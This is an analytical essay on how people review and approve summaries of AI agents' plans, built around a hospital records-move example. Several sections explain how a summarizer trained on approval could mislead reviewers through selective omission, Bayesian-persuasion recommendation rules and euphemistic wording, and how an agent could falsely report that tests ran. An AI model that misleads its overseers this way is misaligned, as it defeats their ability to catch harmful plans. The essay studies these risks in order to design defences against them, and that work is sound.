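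This works well for showing what a task required, but less well for deciding whether to approve a particular plan. Every successful plan includes the landmarks, so the reviewer can avoid one only by giving up the goal. The choices she could change while keeping the goal are not landmarks. For example, deleting the backups on day 7 isn't a landmark, because the hospital could move its records without deleting them. If the goal also included ending the old storage contract, the deletion might become unavoidable, but its date would still not be a landmark.

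Another method selects steps by their causal links. A causal link connects an action to a later one that needs its result, and a chain of these links can explain why an action is in the plan. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, describes this as one of the best-known ways to explain an action's presence. The method also works for abstract tasks.

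Verdi finds these links by starting from the goal and working backwards through its actions:

facts needed before an action = (facts needed after it − its outputs) ∪ its inputs

For a loan application, the set of facts starts with only "loan processed". The loan skill produces this result from an account number, an income, a credit score, a valid ID and a loan amount, so the software replaces it with those five facts. If an earlier skill used the account number to look up the credit score, the software then removes the credit score and keeps the account number. It skips any action that produced nothing in the set.

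In the hospital example, a summary of only the linked steps could hide the most dangerous one, deleting the backups. If the goal is for the new system to hold every record, the deletion contributes nothing to it and would be left out. If the goal also includes ending the storage contract, the deletion has a link, but the link shows only its benefit. To reveal the harm, the summary would have to include the steps that threaten a link as well as those that support one. It could also list effects that neither a later step nor the goal needs, since these are likely to be side effects.

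### Where the guarantee stops

Clement and colleagues prove that their summaries capture all the conditions and effects of the underlying actions, but only those written into the formal plan. If nobody recorded that the data team needs the original records, the software would find no threat between steps 93 and 418. The flag for the hospital's plan would stay true, which might reassure the director more than an ordinary summary would.

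Sreedharan and colleagues call Verdi's skill specifications "inherently incomplete". When a skill fails because its specification was wrong, the system removes that use of the skill and plans again. This is reasonable for looking up a credit score, but the hospital can't learn by trial and error whether it needed its backups.

The lists can also become too long to read. In the worst case, no two actions affect the same thing, so the software can't merge any conditions. If each of the hospital's 512 steps had two conditions, each first summary would contain 16, each second summary 128, and the top one 1,024. At five words each, the director would have 5,120 words to read, as many as in all 64 original first-level summaries. Conditions merge when steps concern the same machines or records, so the real number would probably be lower. A program could show her only the conditions that fall under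 a disclosure rule and keep the full list for checking conflicts.

Plans with loops cause another difficulty. De Silva and colleagues exclude tasks that can contain themselves, and Clement and colleagues assume that a fully expanded plan has a finite number of steps. An agent that keeps trying until its tests pass has no such limit. Verdi's specifications limit the number of retries for each skill, partly because repeated credit checks could lower the user's credit score. A similar limit would make an agent's loop finite, but the list of possible effects could still be long.

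The biggest obstacle is probably that most AI agents write their plans in ordinary language. A language model could translate them, but it might lose facts before the reliable part of the process begins. For example, an instruction to "delete the backups when the storage contract ends" contains no date, so the model has to find the contract's end date elsewhere in the plan to record day 7. If the model recorded each of the two conflicting facts correctly 95% of the time, and independently, the software would have both about 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, the software could miss the conflict and pass the plan.

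*ChatHTN* avoids part of this problem by formally defining each abstract task's preconditions and effects before ChatGPT suggests how to break the task down. This gives the language model a precise description of what the smaller tasks should achieve. People still have to write the definitions, which is more practical for work that an organization repeats than for a new kind of plan.

### Approving only the disclosed effects

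A reviewer can also approve a list of effects instead of the plan. Software then checks each action against the list before the agent carries it out, and stops the agent if the action would have an unlisted effect. The laboratory agent described earlier works similarly, with limits such as a maximum number of injections.

Under this arrangement, an omission can cause a delay instead of unapproved harm. Suppose the hospital's summary had not mentioned deleting the backups. On day 7, the agent would reach step 418, find that it had no approval to delete them, and stop. The director would then have to decide on that one step, when the data team could tell her they hadn't finished.

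Delays can also do harm. If the agent stopped halfway through the weekend of the move, the hospital might have its records split between the two systems on Monday morning. If the plan is formal, software can compare all its possible effects with the approved list before work starts, so the director can settle most of these questions in advance. Some gaps in a plan written in ordinary language may appear only when the agent reaches the relevant step.

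The principal also has to decide which effects marked "may" to approve in advance. Approving them all prevents interruptions but gives the agent permission for things it might not need to do. If the principal approves only the "must" effects, the agent has to ask whenever it chooses an option with other effects. A reasonable compromise would be to approve reversible "may" effects in advance and have the agent ask about the rest.

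Limits of this kind depend on how precisely the list describes each effect. The 80-word summary that misled the director did mention that the IT department deletes the backups. If she approved "deletes the backups", a deletion on day 7 would be within her approval, so the software would not stop it. The entry would need to include the date and the fact that the backups are the last copy of the original records.

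The software also has to recognize an action's real effects. If a script called "free disk space" deletes the backups, a check that relies on the script's description will let it run. Counting a laboratory instrument's injections is much easier than predicting everything a computer command might do.

Harm can also come from something the agent fails to do. When TSB tested one data centre instead of two, the missing test had no effect that software could have checked against an approved list. A rule could have required successful tests of both data centres before the move, just as Verdi requires authorization before a skill receives sensitive data. But such a rule works only if the software can confirm that the tests took place. If it accepts an agent's statement that they did, a false report lets the move go ahead.

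## When the summarizer gains from approval

Most of the omissions described so far could be accidental, because the summarizer ran out of room or misjudged which facts mattered. But the agent that wrote a plan may also summarize it, and its developer may have trained it with rewards for getting plans approved. It could then tend to omit details that would make approval less likely.

Suppose half of all record-moving plans delete the backups early and half delete them late. One summarizer mentions the deletion date half the time, whether it is early or late. When it leaves the date out, the chance of an early deletion is still 50%, so the director learns nothing from the omission. A second summarizer mentions 90% of the late dates and 10% of the early ones. It also mentions the date in half its summaries, but when it leaves the date out, the chance of an early deletion is 90%.

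Both summarizers omit the date equally often, and every sentence they write could be true, so a tester couldn't distinguish them by checking faithfulness or counting omissions. The tester could instead give each one pairs of plans that differ only in the date and check whether it drops early dates more often.

This bias can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a company wants summaries that reviewers find useful, so it trains a summarizer by rewarding it each time a reviewer approves a plan. Some of the summaries happen to leave out a worrying date. If reviewers approve those plans slightly more often, training makes such summaries more common.

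### Persuading a principal who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a principal isn't safe just because she allows for the summarizer's bias. Its example is a prosecutor who gains from every conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict, but the same numbers apply to plans.

Suppose 30% of an agent's plans are good and 70% are bad. The summarizer can tell which are which, but the principal can't. She approves a plan if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without a summary, she would reject every plan. If the summarizer always told her the truth, she would approve only the good 30%.

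Instead, the summarizer recommends every good plan and 3/7 of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, the result is as follows.

| | Good plans | Bad plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not recommended | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The principal knows this rule and works out what a recommendation is worth:

chance that a recommended plan is good = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

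That is just enough for her to approve all 60. Half of them are bad, even though she has reasoned correctly. If the summarizer recommended any more bad plans, the chance that a recommended plan is good would fall below one half, and she would reject every plan it recommended.

The summarizer could encourage approval without writing "recommended", by naming the serious problem in 40 of the bad plans and leaving it out of its summaries of the other 30.

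If all wrong decisions are equally bad, the principal gains nothing from these summaries. She is right about 70 plans out of 100, because she approves the 30 good ones and rejects 40 of the 70 bad ones. She would also have been right about 70 if she had rejected every plan without reading the summaries.

A stricter principal is harder to exploit. Suppose a share *p* of plans are good, and she approves a plan only when the chance that it is good is at least *t*, where *t* is above *p*. The summarizer can then get at most *p*/*t* of the plans approved. If *p* is 0.3, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this limit from 60% of the plans to a third, and only one in ten of those approved is bad.

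The situation changes if most plans are good. A principal who knows that 80% are good, and still approves any plan with at least a 50% chance of being good, would approve them all without a summary. The summarizer then gains nothing by informing her, since a vague summary gets every plan approved, including the bad 20%. The hospital's director was in a similar position when she put the chance of a conflict between the two dates at 1%.

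### What the result depends on

The strongest assumption is that the summarizer commits to a rule the principal knows and doesn't depart from it after seeing a particular plan. Without this commitment, the summarizer would gain by recommending the remaining bad plans too. The principal would expect this, so she would learn nothing from a recommendation and would reject every plan.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is realistic in some settings. For example, American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers register a trial's design before enrolling anyone. A language model with fixed weights and instructions comes close to commitment in one way, because its tendencies are the same for every plan. But a principal seldom knows those tendencies. To find the 3/7 figure, she would have to test the model on many plans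 whose quality she already knew.

The calculation also assumes that both sides start from the same 30%, that the principal updates her beliefs correctly, and that she has no other source of information. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can't commit gains no more than one who can. This limit doesn't hold for a principal who takes recommendations at face value, because a summarizer could get every plan approved by recommending it.

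### Reading silence as bad news

Other work from economics is more encouraging. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom analysed a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument in a paper on warranties that year. Both concluded that the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant, even though no rule forces him to.

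The reasoning starts with the most favorable case and works backwards. Suppose a plan deletes the backups on day 7, 30, 60 or 90, each equally likely. The director prefers later dates, and she can verify any date the summary gives.

1. If no summary gave the date, she would expect the average, which is about day 47.
2. A summarizer whose plan says day 60 or day 90 would therefore do better to state it.
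3. Silence now means day 7 or day 30, with an average of 18.5, so a summarizer with day 30 would state that too.
4. Only day 7 is left, and leaving it out reveals it as clearly as stating it.

This requires the director to know that the summarizer had a date to give. In Milgrom's version, the buyer can in effect check the seller's claim to have reported everything he knows.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, a case closer to reading an 80-word summary. If the facts are independent and of similar kinds, the seller can do no better than to report the most favourable ones that fit. The buyer allows for this by assuming that everything left out is no better than the worst fact she was given. But she can't tell a plan whose omitted facts are mildly inconvenient from one whose omitted facts include the loss of medical records. A length limit can therefore prevent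 full disclosure even when the reader knows how many facts there are.

### Facts the reader doesn't know exist

In the example with four dates, the director knew that every plan had a deletion date. Suppose instead that only one plan in ten deletes the backups early, and that for the others there is nothing to report on the subject. If the summarizer never mentions early deletions, the director can infer only that there is a 10% chance of one. She may well approve the plan at those odds, in which case the summarizer loses nothing by leaving the deletion out.

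Accounting researchers have studied this problem with company managers in place of summarizers. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers investors who aren't sure whether a manager has any news. They can't treat silence as proof of bad news, so the manager can release favourable information and withhold the rest. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) also finds that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

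The investors in these models know what kind of news a manager might have, but the hospital's director may not know that the backups matter, so she won't notice what her summary leaves out about them. The summary also omits nearly everything else in the plan, and if she treated every gap as bad news, she would have to reject every plan she received.

Mandatory disclosure rules make omissions easier to catch, but only for the kinds of facts they list. If every summary must have an entry for permanent deletions, a summarizer can omit one only by leaving the entry blank, which the reader will notice, or by falsely writing "none", which someone can check against the plan.

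Readers may also notice that something has been left out and still infer too little from the omission. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple experimental game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to share it with another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, contrary to the prediction that they would disclose everything. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

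How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. A model trained on approvals could adapt to its readers in the same way, because each approval is evidence of what they fail to question. It is harder for the readers to improve. A hospital director, for example, may approve one records move in her career, and if it goes well she will probably never learn what the summary left out.

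### Training on approval

The best-known experiment on this kind of training is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings.

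Wen and colleagues trained small models, now obsolete, on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. To imitate people's habit of running a few easy tests, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They could read the passage and run the programs, and they earned more for correct judgments.

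| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first setting, evaluators were less accurate than chance. They didn't put in less effort after the models were trained, and they spent slightly longer on the programs.

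Some of the trained model's arguments used invented evidence. Others quoted real fragments of the passage that happened to support the wrong answer, which is very close to a selective summary. An evaluator who looked up such a quotation would have found it in the passage. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers, and those models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

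Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined this experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The model that gave out the rewards never received the passage. Neither model could tell which answer was right, so training could do little except make the arguments sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

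They then reran the setting based on general chatbot ratings with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise at the expense of correctness. They didn't see that pattern with the newer model and the shortened passages either, although accuracy stayed close to guessing. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with people. They report that the original researchers considered the limited information part of the design, since human evaluators often have limited information too.

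Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But they argue that the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, in which the model giving the rewards can normally check an answer against its source.

A reviewer who reads an 80-word summary and never opens the plan is in much the same position as a reward model that never received the passage. A company that trained a summarizer on such reviewers' approvals would be deliberately recreating that part of the experiment's faulty setup. The comparison is imperfect because the summarizer would have the whole plan and could describe it accurately, whereas the model in the experiment often had no way to find the right answer.

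Neither team trained a model to summarize plans, so their results don't establish that approval training makes plan summaries selective, or by how much. The misleading coding-agent reports described earlier fit this explanation, but those studies didn't vary how the agents were trained. To test it directly, researchers could reward one summarizer when the reviewer approves and an otherwise identical one when the reviewer decides correctly, then compare how often each leaves out the same planted problem.

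### A summarizer without a stake

The obvious solution is to have a separate model, one that gains nothing from approval, write the summaries. This would help because the harm in the example with 100 plans came from letting the summarizer choose its own rule. If the principal chose the rule, the summarizer would recommend only the good plans, and she would approve 30 plans, all of them sound, instead of 60.

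But a stake can return unnoticed if a company trains the separate model on how useful readers find its summaries. If the company collects those ratings before anyone knows how the plans turned out, readers can't mark a summary down for omissions they haven't noticed. Reducing a stake without removing it may not help much, since Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing the sender's and receiver's preferences closer together can lead to less communication.

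Even a neutral summarizer would depend on a plan written by an agent that may gain from approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to report the results of his investigation in full, but he still gains because he decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The hospital's agent could similarly choose what to check before writing its plan. If it never checked who would still need the backups after day 7, the plan would contain no warning for the summarizer to pass on.

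The agent could also adapt its wording. Suppose its training rewards approval, and the separate summarizer tends to drop anything that sounds like housekeeping. Plans that call the deletion "routine storage maintenance" would then be approved more often, and the agent would learn to write that way, even though the summarizer had no bias of its own.

Separating the two roles therefore works best if the principal also controls what the agent must investigate and what the summarizer's training rewards. For example, the summarizer could be rewarded when a reviewer working from the summary makes the same decision as other people who read the whole plan. A company could pay for these full readings only on a sample of plans, and those readers could miss problems too. Plans with planted problems would cost less, because the right decision is known from the start. The principal could also add a critic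 model that is rewarded for finding reasons to reject the plan. The critic would select details that favor rejection, so the principal would need time to read both accounts.

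## Automated checks for what a summary left out

A program can check a summary for false claims by searching the source for support for each sentence. An omitted fact has no sentence in the summary to check, so the program has to start from the source to find it. Because every summary leaves out most of its source, the program also has to decide which omissions matter.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this task. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 language models both the original and the shortened copy, and asked which lines were missing. The best average F1 score was 71 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes. Added lines were much easier to find. The three models tested on poems with inserted lines scored close to 99.5.

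Fu and colleagues suspect that attention, the mechanism language models use to relate one piece of text to another, has nothing to act on where text is missing. Scores rose by an average of 35.7% when a marker showed each gap. The models tested all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. But checking a summary is harder than this test, in which every surviving line matched the original word for word and every missing line counted as an omission.

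### Critics that name flaws

A model can also help people look for gaps in a summary. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI to write short critiques of summaries. They then asked people to find flaws in summaries of passages of up to 3,840 tokens, with or without eight of the model's critiques. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the critiques pointed out missing content.

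Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose. People found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. Even with help, they missed more than half of the hidden flaws, in passages less than a tenth as long as the hospital's plan. The help didn't seem to make them accept bad criticisms. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't.

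The model could sometimes identify a poor summary without naming the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. A reviewer who gets no useful criticism from such a model might therefore approve a summary that the model would have rated as flawed. Showing the rating next to the critiques would at least reveal the mismatch.

These models are long obsolete. More recent systems give a language model a narrower task by splitting the search for omissions into two parts. One part estimates a fact's salience, and the other checks its coverage, meaning whether the summary includes it. An omission is a fact that is salient but not covered.

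*Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a similarity score trained to reward texts that keep nearly all of a source's facts. On 1,600 summaries of news articles, the correlation between this score and experts' ratings of factual consistency was 0.02, down from 0.21 for the model before that training. The correlation probably fell because the score penalized good summaries for leaving out facts, as any summary must.

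### Questions put to the summary and the source

One way to test coverage is to write questions about the source and try to answer them from the summary. Earlier question-based tests did the reverse. As *QFS-Composer* (2026) explains, QAGS picks out names and similar items in the summary, writes a question that each one answers, and looks for the answer in the source. This can catch false claims but not omissions, because every question comes from something already in the summary.

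A later method, QuestEval, adds questions written from the source and weights each one by its relevance to the text. If a heavily weighted question can be answered from the source but not from the summary, the score falls. The test is therefore reliable only if the weights reflect what is important.

The result also depends on how strictly the check decides whether a summary answers a question. *LongSumEval* (2026) instructs the model to answer only from what the summary states explicitly and to return "UNANSWERABLE" otherwise. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) is less strict and counts a question as answered if the summary gives a reader enough information to answer it.

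Suppose a program tests the 80-word summary with the question "Does the hospital's data team finish its repairs before the IT department deletes the backups?" Under the strict standard, the summary doesn't answer the question, so the program reports a gap. Under the softer standard, a model might answer yes because the summary mentions the repairs first, which is the same mistake the director would make. A program that checked only whether the question had an answer would then pass the summary. Comparing that answer with the one from the plan would show that the summary is misleading.

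### Changing one fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests coverage without asking questions. It changes one fact in the source and measures whether the unchanged summary becomes a less likely description of the source.

A language model can assign a probability to each successive token of a given text. The method averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole summary:

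likelihood(summary, source) = average of log p(token | source, earlier tokens of the summary)

It does this once with the original source and once with the altered one:

change = likelihood(summary, original source) − likelihood(summary, altered source)

Altering a fact in the source should make the summary much less likely if the summary contains that fact, and should have almost no effect if it doesn't. A small drop in likelihood is therefore evidence that the summary omitted the fact.

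In one example, the source reports that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. One summary repeats the figure, while another mentions only "a large share". Karkehabadi and colleagues replaced "nearly three quarters" in the source with "two thirds", then "one half", then "one third", and averaged the results. As expected, the likelihood of the summary with the exact figure fell more than that of the other summary.

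The evaluation used 80 pairs of summaries built from records of meetings. The two summaries in each pair were the same except that one omitted a fact, which might be a quantity, a qualification or the reason for a decision. The metric was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the method gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary that omits the fact than to a randomly chosen one that includes it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

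The ranges below cover four small open models, each of which the researchers used in turn to calculate the likelihoods.

| Change to the source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact, averaging over several replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| Replace the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Delete the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Use a replacement that belongs to another example | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
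| Replace the fact once, adjusted for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

The best of the other methods the researchers tried, which used a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, scored 0.640. A method closer to a simple critic, which gave a model the source and the summary and asked it eight times whether something was missing, scored only 0.552. The researchers built simplified versions of some of these methods themselves, so the originals might do better.

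The results for unrelated changes are close to chance, which suggests that the method responds to the chosen fact. The last row is less encouraging. Karkehabadi and colleagues also rewrote the passage without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "simple" with "straightforward". Their method responded to this too, although a pure test of coverage would not. When they subtracted this response, AUROC fell to slightly below that of the best rival method, although the comparison covers only 76 of the pairs. Much of the original signal seems to come from shared wording, and a summary of a plan usually rewords it.

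The method also had trouble with a vague duration. In one pair, the full summary gave a period as "two years" and the other as "several years". Changing the source to "four years" should have affected the full summary more, but it affected the "several years" summary more. The check might similarly miss the vagueness in a plan summary that mentioned deleting the backups "soon after the move".

The benchmark has only 80 pairs. An automated audit found construction faults in 12 of them, though excluding those barely changed the results. A more basic limit is that someone has to choose which fact to check before the test begins. The researchers say this choice is outside the scope of their method.

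### Learning salience from doctors' summaries

Lin and colleagues used software called OmitEHR to find possible omissions in summaries of hospital stays. Its main purpose is to choose the facts that matter, which it learns to do from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were widely used.

The researchers collected the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, totalling 2.9 million sentences, along with the doctor's summary of each stay. GPT-5-mini labelled every sentence in the notes as directly stated in the summary, indirectly reflected in it, or absent from it. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict from the notes alone which sentences a doctor's summary would reflect, and used its prediction as the salience score.

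For a new patient, the software scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the *K* highest, with *K* set to 100. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of these, and the possible omissions are the ones it doesn't cover:

possible omissions = TopK(sentences in the notes, by salience) ∩ {sentences with coverage = 0}

The underlying labels involve a good deal of judgement. Two clinicians independently labelled the same 300 sentences and agreed on 81% of them, with a kappa of 0.647. GPT-5-mini agreed less with the clinicians, with kappas of 0.454 and 0.414. The clinicians also agreed less with each other, at 0.43, when they later judged whether a missing sentence was a clinically meaningful omission.

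In the blinded review of 25 hospital stays described earlier, the clinicians also judged ten candidates per summary from a system that used a language model for both parts and prompted GPT-5-mini to score the importance of every sentence. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 3.32 of the ten, compared with 5.64 for OmitEHR, and both clinicians confirmed 0.68, compared with 2.84 for OmitEHR.

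OmitEHR's advantage came from its lower-ranked candidates. At least one clinician confirmed its top candidate in 48% of cases, compared with 52% for the other system. When clinicians rejected a candidate, it was usually because they considered it unimportant, and less often because the summary already covered it. Judging importance was therefore harder for both systems than detecting what the summary had left out.

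Checking one summary with OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents, depending on the language model. Using the same language model for both parts cost about six times as much. Labelling the 5,000 admissions added a one-time cost of $678. The language model checks at most 100 sentences, so a longer record doesn't raise the cost much.

On average, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of the sentences that the labels marked as salient, so the rest never reached the coverage check. Many of those missed sentences were only indirectly reflected in the doctors' summaries, and a version of the model trained only on directly stated facts reached 78.5% on those facts. The detector can still miss omissions, but Lin and colleagues measured only how many of its suggestions were right, because counting the missed omissions would have required the clinicians to read about 580 sentences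 for each admission.

### Limiting how much a check misses

Every automated check needs a cut-off for what to flag. A cut-off that is too strict hides real omissions, while one that is too lenient gives the reader back most of the source. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets its cut-offs with statistical methods that limit the average rate of misses.

They use the simpler method, conformal risk control, for false sentences in a summary. It needs a set of *n* calibration documents in which the false sentences are already known. The program lowers the number of warnings as far as it can while keeping to this rule:

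(documents with a false sentence that got no warning + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable risk. With 99 documents and α = 0.15, at most 14 documents can contain a missed false sentence. The extra 1 in the rule counts the next document as a failure in advance. If new documents come from the same population as the calibration set, the chance of missing a false sentence in the next one is at most 15% on average.

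Omissions need two cut-offs. GPT-5-mini scores each source sentence for importance and for coverage, and the program shows the sentence to the reader only if it seems both important enough and missing enough. The loss for one document is the share of its important omissions that the program fails to show:

loss = important omissions not shown / all important omissions

The two cut-offs have to be set together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance cut-off and then added a coverage cut-off without recalibrating, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%.

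They therefore use a related method called Learn-Then-Test. The program lists 441 pairs of cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with those that show the most text. It tests them in that order on the calibration documents and stops at the first pair that lacks strong enough evidence of an average loss below 15%. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that shows the least text. The researchers can then be 95% confident that the average loss on similar documents is at most 15%.

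The results on five kinds of text show how much reading that takes.

| Source text | Average sentences | Average loss | Share of source shown | Documents with at least one omission missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 2.0% | 26% | 3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 5.7% | 29% | 12% |
| Notes on a hospital stay | 115 | 10.4% | 62% | 63% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 7.4% | 72% | 56% |
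| All notes from an admission | 359 | 9.1% | 66% | 94% |

The average loss stayed below 15% for every kind of text. But for the three longest kinds, the program showed the reader well over half of the source and still missed at least one important omission in most documents. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers the average share of omissions missed, not the chance of missing any. The loss also counts all important omissions equally. A check that showed 19 less serious ones and missed one that could kill a patient would have a loss of 5%. Bedi and colleagues note that the method could give more weight to serious omissions, but they had no validated weights to use.

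The guarantee also depends on who decides what counts as important. GPT-5 decided this, using a human-written summary of each document as a guide. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the conversations, the average loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, compared with 3.3% by GPT-5's. Fifteen conversations are too few for a precise figure, but a reviewer who shared the second clinician's standards would see a loss above the promised 15%.

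Three clinicians also tried the system in an experiment with 75 reviews. They highlighted 50.4% of the important omissions without it and 60.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The second figure rises to 79.0% if it also counts omissions that the program displayed, which the clinicians may have ignored. Reviews took no longer with the system.

### Checking the summary of a plan

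For a plan with several levels of summary, these checks have the advantage of comparing the top summary directly with the original steps. If the first round of summarizing dropped the date for deleting the hospital's backups, the check could still find the omission. The raters in the experiment by Wu and colleagues couldn't do this, since they saw only the level below.

Heavy shortening makes the coverage half of the check much less useful, though. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the AI summaries at least partly covered three quarters of the 100 most salient sentences, so the coverage check removed most of the list. An 80-word summary has room for about ten facts, so nearly all of the 100 sentences would be listed as missing. At 16 words each, they would take the hospital's director eight minutes to read. If each step had five sentences, those 100 would be only about 4% of the plan. The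 salience score would almost entirely determine whether they included the deletion date.

That score is hard to get for plans. Lin and colleagues had thousands of past cases, each with a summary by a doctor who knew the patient. No such archive exists for new kinds of plans written by AI agents. A company that approves similar software changes every week could build one, but the hospital could not.

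A model trained on an archive would also learn what past writers chose to include, which may not be what mattered. If it were trained on memos by TSB's IT function, it would learn to give changes in testing a low score and repeat that mistake in every summary it checked. To avoid this, the training labels would have to reflect how past plans turned out.

Bedi and colleagues' approach needs far fewer examples, since 19 calibration documents are enough for a 15% limit with 95% confidence. With that few, the program would still show nearly all of a long text, and they found it took 50 to 100 documents to reduce the amount of reading to near its final level. Someone would have to label the omissions in each document. Reading 19 plans as long as the hospital's would take about 65 hours at the director's speed, before any labelling.

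The guarantee would hold only if the plans used for calibration resembled the next one, so it would not cover a new kind of plan. It would also fail if the agent learned to describe deletions differently after calibration.

Testing for specific facts doesn't require an archive, but someone has to name the facts first. A program could avoid the need for names by altering every step in turn. With three replacements for each of the hospital's 512 steps, the method by Karkehabadi and colleagues would have to score the summary 1,537 times. Even if every score were right, the director would learn only that the summary leaves out roughly 500 steps.

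The disclosure rules described earlier could supply a shorter list of questions. For each permanent deletion in the plan, the questions could be what the agent will delete, when, and whether anything still depends on it afterwards. A program would answer them once from the plan and once from the summary.

| Question | Answer from the plan | Answer from the 80-word summary |
|---|---|---|
| What does the IT department delete? | The old system's backups | The old servers' backups |
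| When? | Day 7 | Unanswerable |
| Does anything still need them afterwards? | Yes, the data team until day 30 | Unanswerable |

The last question is the most valuable because it connects two dates that a check scoring one sentence at a time could rank as unimportant. OmitEHR uses the rest of the record when it scores a sentence, but this raised its AUROC by only 0.003.

Answering that question from the plan is still difficult, because a model would have to connect steps 93 and 418. But it would have something specific to look for, unlike a critic asked whether anything is missing. If it wrongly reported that nothing needed the backups, the program would show the director a reassuring answer to the question that should have stopped her. It would be safer to have the model list every step that mentions the original records, so that she or the data team could check the answer against a handful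 of steps.

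## How drill-down works and what it costs

With drill-down, the hospital's director can look for what a summary left out herself instead of relying on a program to find it. She can open any summary and read the passages beneath it, down to the original steps. This lets her read any part of the plan, but she has to decide where to look.

### Overview first

Drill-down comes from research on displaying large amounts of information on a screen. In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman condensed the idea into a rule for designers: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." The user starts with the whole collection, narrows it to the part that interests her, and opens individual items only when she wants them.

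Ten years earlier, George Furnas had proposed a way to calculate which items to show. He compared it to a fisheye lens, which enlarges whatever is in the middle and still keeps the surroundings in view. If a reader is looking at item *y*, her interest in another item *x* is:

degree of interest(*x*, given *y*) = importance(*x*) − distance(*x*, *y*)

In a tree, an item loses one point for each link between it and the top, and another for each link between it and the item the reader is looking at. The program shows every item that scores above a chosen cut-off.

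Suppose the director is looking at step 418, which deletes the backups. It is three links from the top, so it scores −3, as does every summary above it. The seven steps beside it score −5, as do the seven summaries beside each of the two summaries between it and the top. If the program shows everything that scores −5 or higher, she gets 25 passages, which take ten minutes to read. Step 93, which contains the conflicting deadline, is six links from step 418 and three from the top, so it scores −9. That is the lowest score in the plan, so step 93 would be among the last things the program showed her.

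Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card later compared people searching for information with animals looking for food. They used the term "information scent" for the cues, such as the wording of a heading, that a reader uses to guess what is beneath it. Each summary in a tree therefore needs to both inform the reader and help her decide whether to open it. "Closing down the old equipment" is an accurate heading for the steps around 418, but a reader couldn't tell from it that one of them puts patient records at risk.

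Summaries regularly give little hint of some important facts in the full text. According to *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), the abstracts of scientific papers often omit or heavily condense when a method applies and how it fails. Someone who used abstracts to decide which papers to open would get few clues about either.

### The parts of a drill-down interface

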